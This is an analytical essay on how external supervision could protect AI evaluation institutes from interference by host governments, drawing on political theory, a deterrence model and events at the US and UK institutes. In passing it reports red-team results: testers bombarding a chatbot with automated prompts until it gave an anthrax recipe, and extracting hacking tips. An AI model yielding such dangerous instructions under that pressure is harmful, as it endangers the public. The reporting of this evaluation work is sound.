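# Keeping Internationally Supervised AI Evaluation Bodies Independent of Their Host Governments

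## What external supervision and independence mean for an AI evaluation body

An AI evaluation body tests AI models' capabilities, their risks and the strength of their safeguards, and reports what it finds. Most of the well-known ones belong to national governments. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, France, Singapore, Australia and India have since set up similar institutes.

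The models that an AI evaluation body tests are used all over the world, so foreign governments have a stake in whether the results are honest. Letting outsiders supervise the body would be one way to reassure them. But the body would still have to operate in some country, and the host government could use its power over the body's staff, offices and perhaps budget to influence the results. How to prevent this is a question of institutional design that predates AI.

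### From model access to a published result

An evaluation body first needs access to a model, meaning the permission and technical means to test it, often before its public release. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the testers need the developer's consent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American evaluation centre, described such arrangements in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the information, and testers want to measure that as well as the refusal. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so testers don't need the developer's permission.

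The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from spring 2026, describes four experts at Britain's institute trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, it eventually gave them a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot.

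The testers take such results to the company, which tries a fix and reports back. The institute also works with Britain's national security agencies and publishes research. It published its findings on Anthropic's model Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

These steps require someone to decide which models to test, which dangers to test for, how much detail to publish, and when. The wording around a figure like "six hours" can make it sound alarming or reassuring. A government that wanted a milder report could usually get one by influencing these choices, without falsifying a number.

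### Why a host might want to shape the findings

The host government is the one on whose territory the evaluation body works, and the body is often part of that government's administration. The government's most obvious motive for influencing evaluations is to protect national industry. NIST's undated page on its evaluation centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the centre's tasks, which include evaluating American and "adversary" systems and working to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. An office with both duties has a reason to go easier on an American model than on a Chinese one, though its staff may not act on it.

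Diplomacy also gives a host government a motive to influence evaluations. British testers depend largely on American companies for the models they examine. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A minister in that position could easily want a politely worded report.

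Governments also like secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration is pushing to treat model safety as a national security matter, which calls for executive discretion and secrecy. The AP's November 2026 story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, also reports critics' fear that officials could mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Findings can also embarrass a government, for example by showing that a chatbot it has just bought for its tax offices leaks taxpayers' data.

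Not every restriction is interference. The anthrax recipe should not be published, for example, and even the New York Times agreed to withhold the name of the chatbot. Interference here means that the host uses its power to change what the body tests, concludes or reports for reasons other than accuracy or the safe handling of dangerous details. Outsiders will often struggle to tell interference from legitimate restriction, because hosts can cite "security" for both.

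Closeness to government also has its uses, because a body that no government listens to might achieve very little, however independent it is. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, describes itself on its website as sitting "in the heart of the UK government" and lists the backing of the prime minister's office among its resources.

### Supervisors, split control and three kinds of independence

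An external supervisor is a foreign government, an international organisation or an outside funder with a formal say over the body. A foreign ministry is a supervisor if the host needs its consent to dismiss the director, but an embassy that only receives an advance copy of a report is not. Under split control, the host and an external supervisor each make some of the decisions. For instance, the host might pay the salaries while a committee of foreign governments picks the director. Full external supervision would give outsiders the final say on every decision that matters.

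Even then, the body would be in the host's territory and subject to its police, courts and visa rules, unless a host agreement exempted it. A host agreement is a treaty or contract that sets the body's legal status, immunities and duties in the host country. Some external supervisors also have a funding lever, which is money or another benefit they can withhold if the host interferes.

External supervision mainly protects an evaluation body from its host government's influence. The body can also lack independence from its funders or from the AI developers whose products it tests. These are separate problems, because fixing one can worsen another. For example, a body that takes foreign money to avoid depending on its own ministry then depends on a foreign funder with its own interests.

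Independence from AI developers is harder to achieve, because they control the models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports criticism that the earliest institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Private evaluation firms are in an even weaker position because, as the Associated Press noted, the big AI companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations. Adding foreign members to a supervisory board does not by itself change this dependence on developers.

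When an evaluation body accepts outside money, its funder can also be an AI developer. Amazon Web Services, whose parent company builds AI models, is among the backers of a research fund run by the British institute, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The fund pays for research into keeping AI systems under control, which is separate from the institute's tests of models, so this backing is not evidence of bias in those tests.

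### Five points at which a host can interfere

A host government can influence an evaluation body through its appointments and dismissals, budget, access to models, publications and continued existence. The examples below are invented.

Whoever can dismiss an evaluation body's director seldom needs to, because the staff know about that power and act accordingly. Suppose a director tells a newspaper that a popular domestic model gives usable advice on poisoning a reservoir, and within a month the minister replaces her with a deputy who prefers to consult industry first. Later directors will know to do the same without being told. In Britain, the government makes the senior appointments, and one person can hold posts both at the evaluation body and in government. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also announced that Leung would advise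 the government's AI Taskforce on security.

An evaluation body's budget has to cover computing power as well as salaries, because testing large models requires a great deal of computing. The British institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. If a finance ministry responded to a critical report with a general round of cuts that halved the institute's computing time, the institute could still test small models, but not the large ones that prompted the report.

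Unlike the other points, model access is usually granted by the developer, so the host works through the developer. A trade ministry might remark to a company with a pending export licence that it would be premature to share a new model with a body that has foreign officials on its board. If the company complies, there is no written order for anyone to challenge. Other governments can also put pressure on developers. In September 2026, according to press accounts, the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from British testers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts the episode. A founding agreement between the host and the supervisor would not bind a third government.

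Delay is the simplest way to interfere with publication, and it requires no censorship. Suppose a report on a model's skill at cyberattacks is ready in March, but the ministry asks for a security review that lasts until November. By then, two newer models have replaced the one in the report.

Finally, the host can merge, move or abolish the body. For example, a prime minister could fold the testing institute into an agency that promotes AI exports. All the staff might keep their jobs, yet the testing programme could be gone by the next budget.

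If one of these routes is blocked, a host government can use another. A host that has promised not to dismiss the director can still cut the computing budget, and one that has guaranteed the budget can withhold the reports. Protecting four points out of five still seems useful, because some routes are slower or more visible than others. A host that has to abolish an institute publicly, when it could once have made a quiet telephone call, faces greater consequences for the same result. How much greater depends on who is watching and what they can do about it.

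### Formal and actual independence

Formal independence is the protection from interference that the law or the founding agreement provides. Actual independence is freedom from interference in practice. Either can exist without the other. The British institute sits inside a government department, yet it publishes its research and, according to the New York Times, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The UK government promised in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, to make its work available to the world, but this is a policy document, and ministers could drop the promise. Conversely, a body could have a strong statute and a director with a fixed term who still calls the minister before publishing anything.

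A body's formal independence can be read in its governing documents, but its actual independence has to be inferred. This is difficult because effective interference leaves little trace, and staff who expect trouble may drop a test before anyone asks them to. A record with no sign of interference can also mean that the body never found anything its host minded. The most informative cases are those in which a finding hurt the host and the host had the means to suppress it.

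### The British and American institutes and their network

Britain's institute began as a government taskforce in April 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Its official purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It belonged to the science ministry until July 2026, when the prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, as part of a general reorganisation (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute says the government gives it £66 million a financial year. It has no regulatory powers. It cannot compel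 a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it that power would take legislation.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and receives $10 million a year. It too relies on voluntary agreements with developers, which allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

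The centre does not yet have a law of its own, so its mandate rests largely on directives from the commerce secretary. A House committee advanced a bill to give it one in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In late November, the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, still hoped to pass it before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

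Both belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which dates from a 2024 agreement in Seoul between ten countries and the European Union. Each government pays for its own institute, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* describes an agreement that largely lets each decide how its institute should work. The members share methods, and several institutes have run joint tests of the same models. The network has no regulatory powers over developers, but one member, the EU AI Office, does have them and enforces the EU's AI Act.

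### How close any body comes to external supervision

As of December 2026, no known AI evaluation body is under full external supervision. There is also no clear case of split control, in which a foreign government or an international organisation has a formal say over a national institute's director, budget or reports.

Britain's AI Security Institute cooperates with other countries, sometimes closely, in ways that let foreign partners see and do more but not overrule the Cabinet Office. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 that their institutes would share research findings and information on AI capabilities, and the agreement allows for staff exchanges, according to *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, a release from the British science ministry (DSIT). Invited foreign partners can also run standard tests on a British platform, according to an OECD database entry,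 *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further and opened the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries, in a statement published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

External funding comes closer to supervision. Canada's AI safety institute, a foreign public body, helps pay for the British-run research fund that Amazon also supports. But the money goes to outside researchers and gives Canada no influence over how Britain tests models.

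The EU AI Office also comes close to being externally supervised and independent, but falls short in a different way. Unlike a national institute, it is not run by a single state. However, it is part of the European Commission and answers to it much as the British institute answers to the Cabinet Office.

The only evidence of what happens when a host government and an external supervisor fall out comes from institutions outside AI that have been through it: anti-doping laboratories, statistical offices, oil-revenue schemes, anti-corruption bodies, and courts with both national and foreign judges. Within AI evaluation, the national institutes show how governments treat their own testers, and joint tests and pooled funds provide a little evidence on sharing control across borders. Theory can suggest when a host would keep a promise not to interfere, legal texts show what a founding agreement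 can guarantee, and statistical studies in other fields have measured whether independence on paper goes with independence in practice. The institutions outside AI are an imperfect comparison because an AI evaluation body may need a model that belongs to a company in a third country, which neither the host nor the supervisor controls, whereas a statistical office works on its own country's accounts.

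## Theory: when a host government keeps its promise not to interfere

No higher court or police force can make a government keep a promise to foreigners that it will leave an evaluation body alone. The government will probably keep its promise only while it expects to lose by breaking it. The political scientists Stephen Krasner and Aila Matanock have studied this problem in states that let outsiders help run their police, treasuries or courts. Most of those states were weak or bankrupt. Governments with AI testing institutes are mostly far stronger, so the theory has different implications for them.

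### Why a government would accept outside supervision

When a government has an obvious motive to cheat, others may not believe its promises even when they are sincere. *Credible Power Sharing Agreements* formally models a new democracy in which the majority party could cooperate before a vote and turn repressive afterwards. The minority foresees this and may rebel first, so the majority gains if it can make a promise that it cannot later break. Krasner (2004) describes a milder version of the problem in *The Hole in the Whole*. China wanted investors to trust that Hong Kong's economic rules would survive the British departure, so it let judges from other common-law countries sit on the territory's highest court. A government that hosts an AI evaluation body might similarly want foreign regulators to accept the body's tests of a domestic company's model. If the regulators suspect the government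 of editing the reports, they will repeat the tests or ignore the results.

A government may also keep its promise simply because it needs money. The Ottoman Empire could not pay its foreign debts in 1875, and in 1881 it gave a council chosen by its creditors control over several revenues, including the salt and tobacco monopolies. It disliked the arrangement, but Krasner points out that it had no other way to regain access to international loans.

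Outsiders can also bring expertise or distance from local quarrels. After a coup in Fiji in 2000, the country's police commissioner came under suspicion, and the government asked Australia to nominate a replacement (Matanock 2009, *Learning to Share*). A small country might accept foreign supervisors for its AI institute because they bring testers, computing power and working relations with developers that it could not get on its own.

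A government can also use an agreement with outsiders to bind its successors. Matanock (2014) argues in *Governance Delegation Agreements* that a weakening coalition may gain from such a deal even if it expects to lose office, because the deal limits its opponents too. A science minister who thinks the next government will be softer on AI companies has the same reason to sign a treaty now.

### Krasner's condition: a bargain that enforces itself

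*Sharing Sovereignty* (2004), Krasner's fullest account of his proposal, argues that advice and temporary international administration were inadequate for badly governed states. He proposes shared sovereignty, in which a recognised government signs an agreement that gives outsiders authority inside some of its institutions for an indefinite period. The government uses its right to make treaties to give up part of its right to be free from outside interference.

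Krasner argues that such an arrangement lasts only if it is a self-enforcing equilibrium, meaning that each party able to break the rules believes it would be worse off if it did. The Ottoman debt council met this condition, because breaking the rules would have closed the loan market to the Ottomans again. Krasner adds that an equilibrium can end when the interests and capabilities that support it change. He also expects local support to help, since citizens who see the shared institution working better than what came before have a reason to punish a leader who wrecks it.

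Krasner's design for oil revenues shows how he would build the condition into an institution. A trust, based in a rich country with reliable courts, would hold all the income from a project in an escrow account. The host government and the World Bank would each appoint half the directors, and no money would leave without a majority vote. Oil companies that paid the host directly would face prosecution in their home countries. The key element, according to Krasner, is that enforcement lies outside the producing country, where its rulers cannot reach it. The equivalent for an AI evaluation body would be to keep the supervisors' money and copies of the test results where the host's ministers have no authority.

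Krasner also proposed central banks with some governors appointed by the International Monetary Fund. A government could still abandon that agreement, but everybody would see it and draw conclusions about its monetary policy. An outsider who cannot stop a host government from interfering can therefore still be useful if the government has to remove the outsider publicly.

### Matanock's conditions: a weak host and enough authority

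Matanock studied treaties that give an outsider legal authority inside a host state for a fixed term. These treaties are rare, and she argues that they require three conditions at once. The host must be losing control of public order or of its budget, because governments hand over only as much authority as their weakness forces them to. The outsider must fear spillover, such as terrorism or drug smuggling, but not so urgently that it invades. And the host's governing coalition must be broad enough to ratify the treaty.

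In her account, whether the agreement then works depends on how much authority the outsider got. An outsider with the final say can carry out complex tasks, which need many organisations to coordinate, while one that only shares decisions with the host can manage simpler tasks.

Her main comparison is between two neighbours in the Pacific. In 2003 the Solomon Islands' treasury was regularly empty, and militias were extorting what came in. The government gave an Australian-led mission legal immunity and command over policing. The mission brought more than 2,000 people to a country of under half a million. Recorded homicides fell from 17.6 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 4.3 in 2004. Papua New Guinea was in less trouble and resisted a similar offer. Its courts rejected immunity for the Australians, and it got a much smaller programme in which Australian and local officials made decisions jointly.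 Homicides did not fall comparably there.

This is suggestive, but the two missions differed greatly in size as well as authority, and a collapsed state has more room to improve. The Solomon Islands homicide figures also come from one source through 2003 and another from 2004 onward. Matanock believes the two sources are comparable, and other indicators, such as child mortality and tax collection, improved as well.

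She also compared 15 civil wars after which the host consented to United Nations peacekeepers with 15 similar wars without such a mission. Fighting resumed in 27% of the cases with peacekeepers and 60% of those without. The difference is no longer statistically significant if three disputed missions are excluded from the consent-based group, and it doesn't show how much authority the peacekeepers needed. Her evidence that shared authority is enough for simple tasks comes from Guatemala, where a UN-backed commission won convictions in seven of the 11 cases it prosecuted alongside local prosecutors, while the national conviction rate for serious crimes was below 10%. But the commission's proposals for reforming the institutions often failed because Guatemalans made the final decisions.

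Matanock's reasoning implies that a rich, stable country hosting an AI institute would offer outsiders joint authority at most. Joint authority might be enough for running a standard set of questions on a model the testers already have. It seems less adequate for testing an unreleased model, which requires the developer, the intelligence services and the publishing staff to cooperate.

In *Sovereignty Sharing in Fragile States*, Ciorciari drew on more than 150 interviews to examine how later ventures fared, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Most rested on grudging compromises, and outside pressure could make a reluctant government keep its promises only for a while. The host always keeps the right to withdraw its consent, and using that right gets easier as the state recovers and the outsiders lose interest or become too invested to leave. A strong state hosting an AI evaluation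 body would start out in the position that these governments reached only after years of recovery.

### A simple model of the host's choice

This model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Let G be what the host gains by interfering, for example by suppressing a report that would lose a national company its export orders. Let B be the host's yearly benefit from supervision, in money, computing time or foreign trust in its results. The host discounts the future at a yearly rate r, so receiving B every year forever is worth B/(1 + r) + B/(1 + r)² + … = B/r today. Let p be the chance that the supervisor detects the interference, and q the chance that it withdraws permanently if it does.

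Interfering then costs the host p × q × B/r on average, and it holds back when

p × q × B/r ≥ G.

Suppose B is £20 million a year, a little under a third of what the British government gives its own institute annually. At a discount rate of 10%, the stream is worth £200 million. If the supervisor has an even chance of noticing interference (p = 0.5) but would then withdraw only one time in five (q = 0.2), the host's expected loss from interfering is £20 million. The host will suppress any report if doing so is worth more than that to it. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the expected loss rises to £144 million.

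The condition is the same if the host is tempted to interfere every year, as long as G is the gain from one year's interference and the host gets nothing more from the body after the supervisor leaves.

| Case | p | q | B (£m a year) | r | Expected loss (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.10 | 20 |
| Better detection only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.10 | 36 |
| Firmer threat only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.10 | 80 |
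| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.10 | 144 |
| Both, but the host can replace £15m of the benefit | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.10 | 36 |
| Both, but the host is impatient | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.25 | 57.6 |

Publishing the body's testing schedule raises p. If the body announces in January which models it will test and when each report is due, outsiders will notice a missing report in June. They are less likely to notice if a host government official calls the director before the schedule comes out and persuades the director to drop a test.

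Automatic triggers raise q. The founding agreement might provide that payments stop 30 days after the host dismisses the director without the supervisors' consent, unless the supervisors vote to resume them. A few reluctant members, who could otherwise block a withdrawal, would then need a majority to keep paying. Because p and q multiply, a supervisor gains most by raising whichever is lower, which in the weak case is the threat to leave.

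B falls if the host finds other money, because only the benefits it cannot replace count as a loss. Chad accepted controls on its oil income in return for World Bank loans, but eventually repaid the loans. A rich country could easily replace £20 million from its own treasury, so B would have to consist mainly of things it cannot buy, such as foreign regulators' acceptance of the evaluation body's results.

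The discount rate matters because politicians leave office. A minister who expects to be gone in two years may care little about money the institute would lose in ten. The last row uses a higher r to represent this.

### Why supervisors often fail to carry out threats

Foreign aid offers the most experience with threats of this kind. *Foreign aid withdrawals and suspensions* (Cheeseman, Swedlund and O'Brien-Udry, 2024) describes a broad consensus that donors rarely carry out their threats. Donors hold back when the recipient matters to them politically or commercially, and they also respond to public opinion at home and to what other donors do.

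A threat to withdraw is also less credible because withdrawal hurts the donor. Swedlund's *Can foreign aid donors credibly threaten to suspend aid?* (2017) explains that aid agencies are under pressure to spend what their parliaments give them, because unspent money looks like money they did not need. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* argues the opposite, that a threat to cut aid should be easier to believe than a threat of trade sanctions, because suspending aid hurts the donor far less than the recipient, while sanctions can hurt both sides about equally. That may be true of a supervisor that only sends money, but a foreign government that joined an AI evaluation body to learn what the latest models can do would lose the test results if it left, perhaps when it needed them most.

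Swedlund surveyed the local heads of 23 aid agencies across 20 African countries, using hypothetical cases and a technique that lets officials answer sensitive questions indirectly. They reported more willingness to suspend aid when the offence affected their own projects, when they paid money directly into the government's budget, and when fewer people at home could block the decision. The survey measured stated willingness rather than action, but events in Uganda fit the pattern. In 2012 donors suspended over $300 million after $11 million of their funds vanished from an account in the prime minister's office. The following year they suspended a little over $100 million in response to a law, widely condemned in the international press, that punished some homosexual acts. The theft had embarrassed the agencies themselves, especially Ireland's, which had to explain the loss during a financial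 crisis at home.

Norway's aid agency has a zero-tolerance policy for financial irregularities but much vaguer rules for political abuses. The international supervisor of an AI evaluation body might similarly react strongly if the host government diverted its grant, but only mildly if the host softened a report. An evaluation agreement could make the rules on political interference clearer by naming events that are hard to dispute, such as a missed publication date or the dismissal of a director before the end of their term.

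Supervisors have to agree before they can act together, and each may hope that another will take on a quarrel with the host. They also want other things from the host. For example, a defence ministry that needs the host's airbases will not want its country's science ministry to start a dispute over a footnote on cyberattacks. If the host is a large country with leading AI companies, nearly every supervisor will want something else from it.

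In *Why conditional aid does not work and what can be done about it*, Svensson (2003) proposed that donors commit money to a group of countries and divide it according to relative performance. Donors would then have a reason to enforce their conditions, because they could punish one government and still spend their budgets. Supervisors of AI institutes could pool their grants in the same way and give an interfering host's share to institutes elsewhere. This would require several hosts willing to compete, and there may not be enough of them.

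Carrying out a threat may still not change a government's behavior. The European Union suspended aid to Ethiopia's government in January 2021 over its conduct of the war in Tigray, and the prime minister did not change course. Governments can also gain support at home by presenting a suspension as foreign bullying, as Cheeseman and colleagues note. In the model, B then shrinks just as the supervisor tries to use it, because the government now benefits from defiance.

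### A body with two masters

Under split control, a director can receive conflicting orders, a problem that neither full national control nor full external supervision has. Suppose the host's security service tells the director to withhold a report on a model's skill at cyberattacks, and the foreign supervisors tell her to publish it. If the agreement does not settle who decides, she will probably obey whichever side can do her more harm, which is usually the government of the country she lives in.

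Matanock distinguishes foreign officials by whom they answer to. Andrew Hughes resigned from the Australian police and became Fiji's police commissioner as an employee of the Fijian government. He answered only to that government and had clear orders, but he left after he and his family received threats following a new coup in 2006. The Australian officials in Papua New Guinea answered to two governments. Australia paid them and set their agenda, while they worked inside local offices under local law. They had Australia's backing, but they had to make decisions jointly with colleagues who answered to someone else.

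A body that answers to two authorities can also end up with too little oversight. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, points out that the taxpayers who fund aid live in a different country from the people it is meant to help, which blocks the normal feedback on performance. Many officials share responsibility without any of them being really accountable. An AI institute that produced poor tests could tell its host that the supervisors had set the priorities, and tell the supervisors that the host had supplied too few staff.

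One remedy is to give each decision to one party. The host might control security clearances and the premises, the supervisors might appoint the director, and the scientific staff alone might decide what the findings are. But Ciorciari found that governments with different aims tend to sign ambiguous agreements because ambiguity makes them acceptable to both sides. Supervisors who insist on clear wording about publication could therefore get no agreement. That may still be better than a vague clause that the host would interpret day to day.

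### Dependence on funders

The most general objection to external supervision is that it replaces dependence on the host with dependence on funders, who may have AI companies of their own to protect and can withdraw for reasons unrelated to the host or the evaluation body. Many donors broke their commitments after the 2008 financial crisis, when parliaments cut aid budgets, according to AidData's *Foreign aid's commitment problem*.

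Making an evaluation body depend on both its host and a separate funder, rather than on just one of them, can still help when the two want different things. If the host wants a gentle report on its own company's model and the funder wants a harsh one, each has a reason to expose the other's meddling. This protection disappears where their interests agree. For example, two governments that have bought the same chatbot for their civil services might both prefer that its failures go unreported.

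Supporters of external funding can reply that the body should have several funders, so that it could survive the loss of any one of them. But this also weakens the deterrent against interference by the host. If five funders each provide £4 million a year and only one of them reacts to interference, the expected loss in the strongest case above falls from £144 million to about £29 million. To avoid this, the funders would have to agree in advance to leave together if the host interferes, and to decide separately in all other cases.

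Long-term grants protect the body from a funder changing its mind, but they can also weaken the host's incentive not to interfere. If the supervisors have irrevocably paid for the next ten years, the host can lose only the benefits that come after that. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, its expected loss is then about £56 million. A better grant would run for ten years and let the funder stop early only for listed acts of interference by the host, never because of a report's findings.

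The remaining rule is that no funder may veto a finding. For this rule to work, funders should see each report when the public does, or at least have no right to demand changes. The rule cannot stop a director from guessing what her funders would dislike. Researchers have tested statistically how much control donors' money buys in other organisations.

### What the model leaves out

The inequality treats the supervisor as a guard with no interest in the findings. It also treats the host as a single person weighing gains against losses, but a minister who suppresses a report may gain all of G while another department loses B. In Papua New Guinea, the treasury led those who wanted to bring in the Australians, while other parts of the government still profited from corruption. The courts eventually sided with the opponents. Some officials also keep promises because they think they should, or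 because their own courts would make them.

The model also leaves out mistaken withdrawals. A host may delay a report for a sound security reason and still set off an automatic trigger. If there were a 5% chance each year that the supervisors withdrew for good by mistake, the £200 million stream would be worth only about £133 million to a host that never interfered, which would weaken the deterrent. A temporary suspension while a neutral panel examined the facts would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also give a guilty host time to bargain.

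The inequality also does not cover tests that staff drop because they expect trouble. In those cases there is no order to discover, so p is close to zero whatever the publication rules are.

Lastly, developers may control part of B, because one of the host's rewards for accepting supervision could be access to their unreleased models. If developers stopped sharing those models, the host would have less to lose from a withdrawal, which would weaken the supervisors' threat even though neither side had broken its promise.

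## How governments have treated their own AI evaluation bodies, 2023 to 2026

The American and British governments announced their AI evaluation bodies in the same month but have treated them quite differently since. In 2026 the White House forced out the American centre's director, stopped most of its published test results and began deciding who could see new models before release. The British government narrowed its institute's remit in 2025 but has otherwise mostly supported it, and the American government caused the worst known disruption to British testing.

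These events are the most direct evidence of how host governments behave towards AI testers, but the evidence is thin because it covers only two countries and several of the American claims come from anonymous officials. No outsider had a formal say over either body, so the events cannot show whether an external supervisor would have prevented anything.

### Directors

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became head of the American centre in April 2026. The White House forced him out after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. The administration was feuding with the company at the time. In February, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen safeguards on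 autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

A director who tests his former employer's models has a conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to keep him out of those tests, and his career history was presumably known when he got the job. The episode shows that the White House is able and willing to remove a director immediately. No report connects his removal to a test result, so it does not show that the White House removed him to suppress a finding.

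Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned in July. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent leader. An acting director who also runs a much larger institute has little time to defend a small unit, and probably little desire to enter a conflict over it.

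No comparable dismissal has come to light in Britain, but appointments there show how close the institute is to the rest of the state. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director, according to Transformer.

### Published test results

In June 2026 the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told the American centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The centre kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as a move by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model evaluation. They resented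 it because they thought the order gave work the centre was already doing to a new group.

The White House had also told the centre to take down an announcement from May about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. This concealed very little, since the press had already covered the announcement in stories such as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it shows that the White House was supervising the centre's website.

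The halt was not complete. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July. The centre found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American comparison models' safeguards did. In late November the centre's home page still listed this assessment under its news.

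Publishing the weaknesses of a Chinese model while keeping quiet about those of American ones is what a government protecting its own industry would do, but security could also explain it. A public report on an open-weight model gives attackers little they could not find themselves, whereas a report on an unreleased American model might give them new information. The centre was already concentrating on Chinese models before June. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and NIST (2025) released an assessment in December that measured how often a model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points.

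The centre still publishes guidance, including advice on how to test models, but it has largely stopped publishing results, which a foreign government would most want to see. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. In October the centre issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls, written with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST is also inviting comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do alone.

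Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the new testing framework, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

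By January 2025, Britain's AI evaluation institute had tested 16 models but had rarely released the results or revealed whether companies had acted on them, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). There is no sign that ministers caused this, and the institute has its own reason to be discreet because it depends on developers' goodwill.

More of its work has since become visible, partly through the developers. Transformer points out that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The American testers may have found less, or their findings may have stayed inside the government. Outsiders cannot tell which, a drawback of secrecy even when nobody has altered a result.

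### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 two former officials told the Associated Press that someone had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The officials stayed anonymous to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Nobody has identified a finding that changed as a result, though an informal arrangement would leave few documents to prove such a change.

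Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has lacked influence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, to which it belongs, blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The centre seems to have tested the model behind this decision only days earlier, but according to Transformer its results had little effect on the outcome, which a handful of presidential advisers fought over. The centre was also left out of the section on AI threats in a White House national security memo that month, and out of Gold Eagle, a programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government.

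Britain's experience gives this argument some support. Jade Leung works for both its institute and the government. The institute also contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the national cybersecurity agency, yet it has kept publishing.

In Washington, though, White House attention had by then led to a dismissal at the centre and an order to stop publishing, and no extra money had followed by early November. Direct access to the president's staff might still get the centre's warnings heard, but it would do little for a foreign regulator, who needs to know what the centre found.

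OpenAI has lobbied for the centre, calling in June for it to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI's global affairs chief also praised the centre's testing and its relationships with companies. This support may be sincere, but developers could also prefer a civilian office they know to security agencies that might delay their releases. Their support could protect the centre from the White House while making it more dependent on the companies whose models it tests.

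### New names and narrower remits

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025, and his department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", as ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* records. Its new work was to promote American innovation and review foreign systems for their effects on US interests.

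The centre's change to its present name in 2026 is much less significant. It resulted from a presidential order that required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

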